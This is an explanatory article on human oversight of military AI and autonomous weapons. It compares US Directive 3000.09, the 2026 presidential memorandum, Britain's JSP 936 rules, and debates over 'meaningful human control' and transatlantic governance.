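# Human oversight of military AI and transatlantic cooperation on defence AI governance

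## What human oversight of military AI means

Human oversight of military AI covers all the ways people direct, check, stop and answer for AI systems that armed forces use, before, during and after the systems act. It applies to two kinds of technology. Autonomous weapon systems, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Decision-support systems analyse data and propose targets or courses of action for a person to decide on. NATO members agree that people must stay responsible for what both kinds of system do. They disagree about what that responsibility requires and whether a treaty should set this out, even though their forces have to be able to fight together.

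### One strike, from detection to attack

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in Just Security, illustrates the difficulties with a hypothetical case. Aerial reconnaissance detects a formation of enemy tanks. Twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to destroy it, but by the time the drones arrive the tanks have scattered for cover.

AI can enter this sequence at several points. It can sort the data from satellites, drones and other sensors, which send headquarters more material than any staff can read. *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, Scherrenburg's paper for NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, describes software that searches this data for patterns and threats in near real time. AI can also propose a target, by recognising the shapes as tanks and ranking the formation above other things the brigade might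 attack. After a commander has approved the target, AI can guide each drone towards it, even if the radio link fails. If the drones do not find the formation at the expected location, AI can search the area and pick out single tanks by itself.

Only that last step makes the swarm an autonomous weapon. The earlier ones may matter just as much to the result, since a commander who approves an attack on a wrongly identified column is relying on the machine's mistake. The commander also approved an attack on a formation, and once the tanks scatter, a drone may find a lone vehicle behind a barn that nobody approved as a target. If the swarm's attack then violated the law of armed conflict, Just Security notes, it is unclear whether or how the commander would be responsible.

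### Where one kind of system ends and another begins

The standard definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The definition's core wording dates from the directive's first version, issued in November 2012, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the 2023 version.

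The same directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may still track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, time the shot and home in on its own. An operator-supervised weapon is autonomous. It selects and engages targets without an operator's approval, but people can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

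The directive's glossary explicitly says that a particular formation of tanks is a specific target group, but a particular model of tank is not. Just Security only infers that a very broad category would not qualify. The chair of the United Nations expert group on these weapons made the same distinction as the glossary at the group's closing session of 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. A group is specific if the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined it themselves. Neither the glossary nor the transcript covers what happens if the group breaks up while the weapon is on its way.

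Real systems do not always fit neatly into these categories. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators chose the final targets on their screens, which suggests that the drones were semi-autonomous. But according to Just Security, the drones could also identify and prioritise targets using computer vision, so the software may have influenced the operators' choices.

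An operator-supervised weapon can change category when the procedure for using it changes, even if the hardware stays the same. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator who supervises and can intervene. In a 2023 interview, its chief executive described a stricter practice, in which the operator must decide whether to engage each target the drone has found. A drone able to work autonomously thus reportedly operates as a semi-autonomous one. Allies could classify the same drone differently, because the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon "is intended" to do, whereas the chair of the UN group said that the group's working description depends on what a system is capable of doing.

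The best-known disputed case of a fully autonomous weapon is the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone that Libyan government forces used in the country's civil war. A 2021 UN report described attacks on retreating fighters and supply convoys with no data connection between the drone and its operator, and some analysts concluded that the drone had selected its own targets. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this. Without a data link, nobody could have intervened during an attack, but somebody may still have picked the target beforehand.

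Systems described as decision support can also act on their own. Scherrenburg uses the term in discussing a missile-defence arrangement in which, once all subsystems show a green signal, the system can respond by itself within set limits, with no human decision left to support. Conversely, the rules for weapons may not cover software that only advises. The American directive does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The UN group's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), concerns combinations of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without human intervention in those tasks. A program that only gives an officer a list of targets seems to fall outside both.

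Even the verbs in that draft are contested. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the chair restored "identify" after others had worried that it would narrow the description, presumably because a weapon would then have to perform three tasks instead of two to meet it. The chair also replaced "user" with "operator" and removed the definition of "lethal".

### In, on and out of the loop

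Public debate mostly uses simpler terms. If a person is "in the loop", the system attacks only after someone approves. If a person is "on the loop", the system attacks unless a supervisor stops it. If people are "out of the loop", no one takes part after activation. "In the loop" roughly corresponds to semi-autonomous weapons, and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones.

These labels describe a person's position but not what the person can do there. An officer is in the loop even with only a few seconds to respond to a target on a screen and no way to find out why the software chose it. The British campaign group Article 36 (2015) told members of parliament that control has to be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". Nominal control means a role like this, which exists on paper but gives the person no real power over the outcome.

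A ship's crew might switch on an anti-missile gun for ten minutes in open water. Nobody approves the individual shots, but the crew knows what the sensor reacts to and has decided where and for how long the gun will run. Article 36's *Killer Robots* acknowledged in 2013 that the legal case for such weapons rests on this combination of understanding the sensor and controlling the setting. The crew is exercising prior control, which means limiting a system's targets, area, duration and behaviour before it acts. The crew may well have more say over what the gun hits than the officer has over the strike on the screen, although the officer's control ranks higher under the labels.

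The loop metaphor also draws attention to the last few seconds before a system acts. By then, the people who tested the system, wrote its instructions and trained its operators have already determined much of what it will do. For this reason, one scheme for assessing human control divides it into six dimensions.

### Law, ethics and military effectiveness

States agree that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons, but ThePrint reported in March 2026 that almost no binding international standards exist specifically for them. The law places duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines, so some person has to be in a position to carry them out.

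The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. A tank is easy to classify. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives a harder hypothetical case, in which a civilian bus carries soldiers for a time but returns to purely civilian use before the strike. A weapon using the earlier information would hit a protected object.

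Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. No formula determines when harm is excessive, so Article 36 concludes that the rule requires a moral judgment only people can make. Precautions are the practical steps that planners and commanders must take to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a less harmful weapon, or calling off an attack when the facts turn out to be different.

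A weapons review is a state's examination of whether its forces could lawfully use a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires these reviews of states that have joined the protocol. Two NATO members, the United States and Turkey, have not joined, though the American directive separately requires a legal review for autonomous weapons that need senior approval.

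The ethical reason for human oversight would remain even if a machine made fewer mistakes than a soldier. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* objects to handing life-and-death decisions to machines as such. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, add that it makes no sense to hold a weapon responsible, and that its autonomy puts a "moral buffer" between people and what they have done. They also note that human drone pilots suffer from fatigue, distress and overload, which slow their reactions and cause errors. Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that machines free of such strain could make war more humane. The ICRC replies that it has not seen better outcomes for civilians in today's most technologically advanced wars. This is a fair objection to the marketing claims,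 but those wars differ in so many ways that they are weak evidence about autonomy itself.

Commanders have their own reasons to want control. They need a weapon to hit its intended target, and the American directive lists many things that can prevent this, including coding errors, jamming, decoys and false signals from the enemy. But human control can also make a force less effective. A faster command cycle can bring an advantage in battle, as Scherrenburg points out, and automated defences can deal with more simultaneous threats than a human operator can follow. A crew that insisted on approving every shot against a mass missile attack might lose the ship. This is probably why armed forces tend to talk about the right amount of control for a given task, while campaigners look for a minimum that applies to every task.

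### "Meaningful human control"

Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty article on weapons reviews, put forward the phrase in its 2013 paper to criticise British policy. A defence minister had just assured the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described a drone that searches an area and reports targets to a supervisor, and called it "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire on the basis of its own sensors. The note said this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles and satisfied the rules of engagement.

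The words "human control" did not rule out much, so Article 36 asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks. Operators and planners would need enough information about the target area, why something had been identified as a target, and the likely effects of the attack. A person would have to take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would have to answer for the outcome. One attack could include several objects, but a weapon that went on to further attacks, each requiring a new assessment of target and context, would no longer be under meaningful human control.

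The phrase "meaningful human control" spread faster than this explanation of it. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observed that people had begun to leave out "over individual attacks". Without those words, the phrase could mean control over a weapon system as a whole, over its critical functions, or over each attack. A swarm that searches for and attacks targets across a valley all afternoon on one order might count as under human control in the first sense but not in the last.

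Governments also disagree about what legal effect the words would have. Turkey told the UN group in 2026 that references to human judgment and control set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law, and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. The United States uses its own term, "appropriate levels of human judgment". The UN draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and supports it with measures such as limits on target types, area, duration and the number of engagements.

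Whether that amounts to meaningful control is disputed. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the draft no longer included a clause on effects that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible. A similar requirement was back in the July 2026 version. The older phrase still appears in the title of ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November. Three days later, states agreed to open a path towards an international agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

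### How NATO and the EU divide responsibility

NATO cannot settle these questions for its 32 members. It decides by consensus, without a vote, so a text passes only if no government objects. This favours wording that everyone can accept, and each government may still interpret it in its own way.

Forces and weapons also remain national, apart from a few assets the alliance owns in common, such as surveillance aircraft. Governments place units under a NATO commander for an operation but keep ultimate command of them. Their troops stay bound by national law, and each state reviews its own weapons. A government can also restrict what its forces may do in an allied operation. These restrictions, called national caveats, can be stricter than the common rules of engagement, the orders governing when, where and how a force may use weapons.

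Suppose an American aircraft had found the tanks, a German officer had approved the formation as a target, and British drones had attacked it. Three countries' rules would apply to the same attack, and they might differ on how to treat the tanks that had scattered.

Twenty-three NATO members also belong to the European Union; the United States, Britain, Canada and Turkey are among those that do not. The EU makes binding law in many fields, but its treaties leave national security to each member state, and decisions on the common defence policy generally need unanimity. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. The European Parliament can call for limits on autonomous weapons, but its resolutions do not bind governments. The EU has more influence through funding, because it helps finance defence research and development and can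 attach conditions to its grants. Once an army has bought a system with its own funds, its national government decides how much human control to require.

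## The American standard of appropriate human judgment

American policy on autonomous weapons rests on a standard in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". Most of its 24 pages set out how officials should decide whether a particular weapon meets the standard, so the word's meaning has to come largely from that procedure.

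Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012. The 2023 revision added AI ethics principles, a flowchart and a working group, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the rewrite, called it "not a major policy change". The revision also reworded the central definition without changing its meaning. The 2012 text, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, refers to "a human operator" and the 2023 text only to "an operator", but the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

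The Pentagon adopted its five ethics principles for AI in February 2020. Personnel must use appropriate judgment and care, and stay responsible for the AI they develop and use ("responsible"). They must try to minimise unintended bias ("equitable"). They must also understand how the technology works, and its data sources and methods must be auditable ("traceable"). AI must have well-defined uses and be tested for them throughout its life ("reliable"), and people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways ("governable"). The principles apply to the Pentagon's AI generally, including decision-support systems, which the directive's rules for weapons do not cover.

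### Design and testing

The directive requires a weapon to complete an attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. Its controls must clearly show a trained operator what state the weapon is in, which actions it will take by itself, and how to activate and deactivate its functions.

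These demands apply to the drones that arrive to find the tank formation gone. If the commander meant the attack to cover one field for ten minutes, a drone should not follow a tank into the next village. But the commander's intention sets the limit, so a commander who meant the drones to search the whole valley all afternoon could also satisfy this particular requirement.

Testers must check the hardware and software, then try the weapon under realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. They must also look for unanticipated behaviour. If the weapon contains AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it on new data. Later changes to the system require new tests to confirm that critical safety features still work. This is important for software because an update could change how a weapon picks its targets without any change visible to the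 operator.

The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, so a weapon does not have to be free of error. An under secretary oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive itself gives no numerical thresholds.

### The two senior reviews

An autonomous weapon needs approval twice unless it belongs to an exempt class. Before formal development, three officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before the weapon enters operational use, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and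 engineering.

At the development stage, the officials look mostly at plans. They must verify that the design will allow appropriate human judgment when the force uses the weapon as expected, that the weapon's method of choosing targets accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that a preliminary legal review is complete. Before fielding, they need evidence from tests and demonstrations that the controls, training and doctrine let crews exercise judgment in practice. Somebody must also be monitoring for changes in the environment, the data or the weapon's use that could make it fail. A working group from the policy, legal, testing, AI and other offices supports the officials.

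An approval covers only what the officials reviewed. If a service substantially changes the algorithms, the missions, the targets or the operating environment, or expects different countermeasures from the enemy, the weapon may need both reviews again.

Four classes of weapon skip the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people;
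- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

Exempt weapons still have to meet the design standard, pass tests and undergo a legal review. Commanders in the field need approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its class.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense may also waive the reviews at the request of any of the four other officials. The directive does not explain what counts as urgent or how long a waiver lasts. The waiver clause does not cover the design standard or the testing rules, which are in other parts of the directive.

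### Two weapons under the directive

The Switchblade 600, made by the American company AeroVironment, is a loitering munition, a drone that waits in the air and then dives into its target. According to Just Security, a person piloted earlier versions for most of the flight and gave up control only for the final dive. The guidance system could then pursue the selected target even without a data link. Such a drone does not need senior review, because a person has chosen the target and the directive expressly allows a semi-autonomous weapon to home in by itself. Officials should record why it is exempt before development and again before fielding.

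The Israeli Harpy has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. If the US Air Force wanted to develop a similar weapon to launch into an area where no one had picked out a particular radar, it would need both reviews. "Enemy radars" is a type of target, so it would not count as a specific target group. The exemption for defensive systems would not apply either, because the weapon would search for radars instead of intercepting an incoming attack.

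The reviewing officials would presumably want to know how far the weapon can fly and how long it searches. They might also ask what it does if a radar switches off during the dive, and whether it can tell an air-defence radar from one at a civilian airport. If the answers satisfied them, they could approve the weapon. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

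Whether a weapon needs senior approval can depend on its declared purpose, as with Anduril's Altius drones. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs approval, but the exemption applies if no mode is *intended* to work autonomously. The Altius drones can reportedly carry out the whole mission alone, but they might avoid senior review if a service documented that an operator would always approve each target. The service would need the senior officials' consent to drop the operator's approval later.

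It is unknown how often the Pentagon has used this procedure. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the department as largely unforthcoming about which weapons have gone through it. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise the deployment of offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and notes that no reports suggest otherwise. But the directive does not prohibit these weapons, and it sets out a process for approving them.

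### The case for a flexible standard

The best argument for "appropriate" is that no single rule on human approval suits every weapon and setting. A missile-defence battery may have seconds to stop a salvo over open sea, while a drone searching for vehicles near a town, with civilians all around, may have half an hour. Requiring a person to approve each shot could keep the battery from firing in time, but a rule loose enough for the battery would give the townspeople little protection. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations described the term in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. That level also depends on the time available, the weapon's function and the ways it might fail.

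Supporters can also point out that the directive requires human judgment at several stages, most of which a standard limited to the moment of firing would miss. An operator can do little about a confusing interface or a target-recognition program that nobody tested in snow, but the officials who review the weapon years earlier can send it back or refuse it. Other stages include the certification of operators and the commander's decision to use the weapon at a particular place and time.

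The standard also leaves room for weapons that might do less harm than the alternatives. According to the White House memorandum of June 2026, AI can make operations more precise and so reduce harm to civilians. If an autonomous weapon could recognise an air-defence radar and call off its attack when a bus drove up, and the alternative was to shell the entire site, forbidding the weapon because no one approves the final strike would be hard to defend on humanitarian grounds. But this weapon is hypothetical, and the memorandum cites no evidence. The directive requires an autonomous weapon to be reliable and lawful, but it does not require a service to show that the weapon would cause less civilian harm than the one it replaces.

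### Why the United States avoids "meaningful human control"

The choice between "judgment" and "control" affects which uses of a weapon are acceptable. An officer who approves a computer's targets without being able to check them has some control over the attacks but exercises hardly any judgment, so this arrangement could fall short of the American standard. A ship's crew that switches on an anti-missile gun in open water could meet the standard because it exercises a lot of judgment, even though nobody controls the individual shots.

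The directive also judges a weapon by whether it does what commanders and operators intended, whether or not anyone can steer it at the time. It defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. Article 36's version of meaningful human control is stricter because it applies to each attack. Accepting it as a fixed minimum would stop the officials from approving some weapons that they can approve now.

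Vagueness is a weaker reason to reject "meaningful human control", because Just Security finds "appropriate levels of human judgment" equally ambiguous, and the United States has defended the ambiguity of its own term as a virtue. In practice, how much the two terms differ depends on who interprets them. Someone who accepts prior control as meaningful would probably approve of many of the directive's limits on time and area. The disagreement is greatest with those who think a person must decide on every attack.

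### Objections and replies

The directive does not require that decision, so an autonomous weapon may attack targets that no person has seen. Pentagon officials sometimes describe the policy as if it were stricter. In June 2026 one told the news site NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. This is wrong in the usual sense of the phrase, because the directive sets out a route for approving autonomous weapons. A better defence of the policy would be that people have already set the limits of the attack and that commanders remain answerable for it. Whether this is enough depends on how well they could foresee what the weapon would encounter.

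Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate level" is or who determines it. The objection about who decides is only partly fair. For a weapon that needs senior review, the three officials decide, and they have a list of things to verify. For an exempt weapon, the decision is made in the ordinary procurement process, and by commanders and operators when the weapon is used. The objection about what "appropriate" means is harder to answer. Earlier approvals and refusals could become a kind of case law, showing what the term means for a given type of weapon. But the Pentagon says so little about the reviews that the wider membership of Congress and allied governments can learn little from what is public.

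Since the directive is a policy and not a statute, an administration can also rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Human Rights Watch noticed that the 2023 text replaced "shall", which signals a legal obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official said that the department's style guide required the change and that it was not meant to alter the meaning. The explanation is plausible, but it shows that only the department can say how binding its own words are. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, had the opposite worry. He told NOTUS that AI moves so fast that a policy may be out of date within six months. If so, a rule that officials can revise quickly has obvious advantages.

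Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, is fairly relaxed about revisions to the directive because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. That is a reasonable guess, since an unreliable weapon can kill a commander's own troops, but it is less reassuring about risks that fall mainly on foreign civilians. Horowitz still favours a law requiring that people have a central role in decisions to use force.

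*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog. Officials had acknowledged that AI weapons and other projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines. The projects surveyed included weapons for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage. This weakens the argument that internal policy is a sufficient safeguard, although it does not show that anyone evaded a senior review.

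### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. It requires the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. The updated directive must fit a policy of faster adoption, which includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It must also ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command.

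The memorandum still calls for safeguards, including rigorous testing and AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and it keeps commanders accountable. But it never uses the phrase "human judgment", so the Pentagon could conceivably satisfy it with a directive that put more weight on monitoring machines and less on what people decide beforehand. It also orders a classified annex, so some of the new policy will be secret. The memorandum's provisions on suppliers bear on the Pentagon's separate dispute with AI developers.

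A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and a former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire, or to harm to allied forces and civilians in countries that host American troops. Those countries might then restrict American access to bases or airspace. An adversary could also try to divide the United States from its allies by manipulating a badly tested system to cause such an incident.

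Gallego asked whether the Pentagon briefs allies when it fields autonomous weapons in their territory or moves them through it, and how often. The 2023 directive does not require such briefings and deals with other countries mainly as buyers or recipients of American weapons. Gallego wanted answers by 26 June, but had received no reply when NOTUS published its article in mid-June.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September. No revised directive appears to have been published by early December 2026, so the 2023 version remains the latest public text. The Pentagon could have missed the deadline, or finished a new version without releasing it.

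### AI in the targeting process

*USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises a June Bloomberg report on a new version of the US military's joint targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon had approved in April but not published. Under the existing procedure, a human operator initiates each action. Under the new doctrine, AI could start some steps itself while a person supervises. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders still decide on the use of force.

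Both accounts can be true. An AI system might check a newly detected column of vehicles and prepare an attack plan unprompted, then leave the decision to fire to an officer, but it would still have influenced which targets reached the officer and in what form. The directive offers little guidance here because it governs weapons. Just Security makes a similar point about "agentic warfare", the company Scale AI's term for AI agents that plan, test and carry out several steps in a row. It is unclear where such agents fit in the Pentagon's categories.

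Members of Congress have tried to close this gap. According to NOTUS, the Senate's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless people exercise appropriate levels of judgment. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, argues that using AI in mission and target planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". Another expert says that conventional planning brings together many specialists who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to tell how an AI system reached its plan.

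### The Senate's draft law

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished this draft on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process into law. A future administration could then not drop them by rewriting a directive.

The draft also makes the phrase more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A new database would log failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear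 targets.

These provisions came largely from a Democratic bill, but the committee's Republican majority accepted them into its base text. They would do little to slow the move towards autonomous weapons, which the committee largely endorsed, and it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. NOTUS complains, mostly rightly, that the bill still does not explain what human judgment would look like. The draft is fairly specific about the features a machine must have, but much less specific about how much time or information a person needs before approving an attack.

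Enforcing the testing rules would also take staff. The draft relies on the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which already has a central role under the directive, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The bill's last confirmed stage is committee approval. It had not reached the Senate floor by mid-June, so its provisions are still proposals.

### A command for autonomous warfare

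Hegseth announced on 30 September that the military would create an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the country's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). According to a 30 November memo, the Pentagon intends to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command begin operating by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, although the memo suggests that the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

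The command is supposed to bring scattered drone programmes together and build uncrewed weapons quickly and cheaply. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", which could change how the directive works. At present the armed services generally develop weapons, test them and certify their operators, while combatant commanders must use the weapons only as approved. The new command might do both. The directive already assigns both sets of duties to US Special Operations Command. But a headquarters under pressure to field large numbers of drones would then be preparing the case for weapons it wanted to use itself. More would depend on whether senior officials and the testing office were willing to delay those weapons.

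## The British standard of context-appropriate human involvement

British policy is that humans should be involved throughout a system's life, from design to withdrawal from service, in ways that depend on the circumstances. The UK Ministry of Defence states in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) that Britain opposes creating or using systems without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout.

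The government wants norms of use and positive obligations that would tell states how to keep autonomous weapons under control, rather than a treaty that bans a class of weapons. It argues that states would struggle to agree on what full or partial autonomy means, and that new technology could make a ban outdated or easy to get around. It would still like states to agree on the characteristics that make a system inherently unable to comply with humanitarian law, so it does accept that some weapons are unacceptable.

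### What counts as involvement

The 2022 policy requires human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the system in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. The ministry gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the ship's defences may have to open fire faster than anyone could react. It considers real-time supervision an unnecessary constraint in such a case. Its default is still for people and machines to work as a team, and it does not regard autonomy as an advantage in itself.

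The ministry also states that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. This promise comes directly after a description of weapons that attack without context-appropriate human involvement, so a weapon with such involvement presumably does not count as fully autonomous. Under the American definition, the ship's defences would be an autonomous weapon if they fired without anyone approving the shots, but Britain could own them without breaking its promise.

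Five ethical principles apply to all the ministry's AI, from office software to weapons. Staff must consider a system's effects on people, including the targets of an attack, and establish who is responsible for it. They must understand it well enough for their role, guard against bias and unintended harm, and show that it is reliable and secure. The ministry convened a panel to advise on these principles. One of its top civil servants chaired the panel, which also included other officials, academics, people from industry and Richard Moyes, a co-founder of the campaign group Article 36. The panel had no part in the policy on autonomous weapons.

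### The rules in JSP 936

In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence turned the principles into detailed internal rules in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. The document uses "must" for requirements and "should" for good practice. As well as weapons, the rules cover software that recognises objects in surveillance images, suggests courses of action or helps with personnel decisions, but not search engines or low-risk office tools.

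JSP 936 does not list permitted or forbidden systems, because the ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does. The ministry accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver ethically, but thinks it "much more likely" that developers can make a given concept acceptable. If a drone doesn't give people meaningful control, developers can modify it or the arrangements around it until it does, so the ministry is unlikely to reject a concept early. The rules do forbid using AI that cannot be assured to an acceptable level of risk, and staff must take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds.

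Each of the UK Ministry of Defence's main organisations, such as the army or the procurement agency, appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that projects have the right processes and people with clear responsibilities. According to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the officer does not test or certify systems, and most risks stay with the people running each project. Every year, each organisation's executive board must give the ministry's second permanent secretary, a top civil servant, a statement of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence.

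A project's ethical risk rating, which combines the likelihood and severity of harm, determines who has to approve it. The organisation can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to a ministry-wide body, and severe or critical ones go to the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. The rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. A team that is too optimistic about its safeguards could therefore rate its project too low and avoid review by the senior officials most likely to question it.

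Outsiders cannot easily check for this. According to *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying a set of training cards on military AI ethics, the toolkit for assessing ethical risk is in the second part of JSP 936, which is not public.

### A target-finding program under the rules

POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, describes a hypothetical use of the Digital Targeting Web, a group of systems that Britain is building to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons. A ground radar detects a suspected enemy tank. The web alerts a commander that a reconnaissance drone is close enough to check. The drone confirms the tank's position, and software matches the tank to the best weapon nearby.

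Suppose the army wants an AI program that recognises tanks in drone pictures and recommends which weapon to use. Before development begins, the project team has to get legal advice and carry out an ethical risk assessment. It must also identify everyone the program could affect, including civilians near the target, and define the conditions in which the program is supposed to work, such as daylight, open farmland and one type of camera. There must be measures to limit what the program does, for instance by place, time or function.

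The team must then analyse which tasks fall to people and which to the software, and show that people stay accountable for the effects. For each agreed use, it must state where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible. In POST's tank example, a commander is involved before the drone checks the target, but POST doesn't mention anyone approving the attack once the software has chosen a weapon. POST may simply have left this out, since in its other example officers at a headquarters confirm a threat and order a jet to shoot it down, but the army's project team would have to state whether a person is involved at that point.

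Much of the remaining work is producing evidence. The team needs separate data for training the program, testing it during development and verifying the final version. Verification must cover the program's whole operating range, including realistic borderline cases such as a burnt-out tank or a tractor under a tarpaulin. The team must also show that the program behaves safely outside that range, for example in snow. If the program takes over from human analysts, the team must consider whether the analysts' performance targets are still good enough.

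Some of the checks most relevant to the commander are only recommended. The team "should" identify other sources of information, so that it knows how much the program influences the decision, and an expert "should" check outputs that support risky decisions. No rule sets a minimum time for the commander to think. The program could therefore pass its technical tests and still leave the commander with only nominal control, though the rules require the team to involve users in design and testing, and their testing might reveal the problem.

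If the team rated the remaining risk as major, a ministry-wide body would decide whether to approve the program. The army would then have to monitor the program in service and test it again after updates. Sending the program's choices straight to an armed drone would be a new use, so the team would have to re-examine how people exercise control and probably reassess the risk, which could send the project to the second permanent secretary or to ministers.

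### Would the United States decide differently?

Britain and the United States differ more in their wording than they probably would in their decisions on weapons. Britain uses "meaningful human control", a phrase that American policy avoids, and calls context-appropriate involvement the means of exercising it. But it does not require a new human decision for each attack. *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (UK Government, 2024) treats human involvement as present wherever authorised and qualified people exercise judgement to influence, direct or limit a system's behaviour. This is close to the American idea of judgment.

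The Pentagon could approve a radar-hunting drone like the Harpy after two senior reviews, and Britain could approve it too if planners limited its area, duration and targets tightly enough. The British government says an engagement at sea might justify more autonomy than one in a complex city, so it might allow the drone over open water but refuse it near a civilian airport. American officials could reach the same result by asking whether commanders could exercise appropriate judgment in each place.

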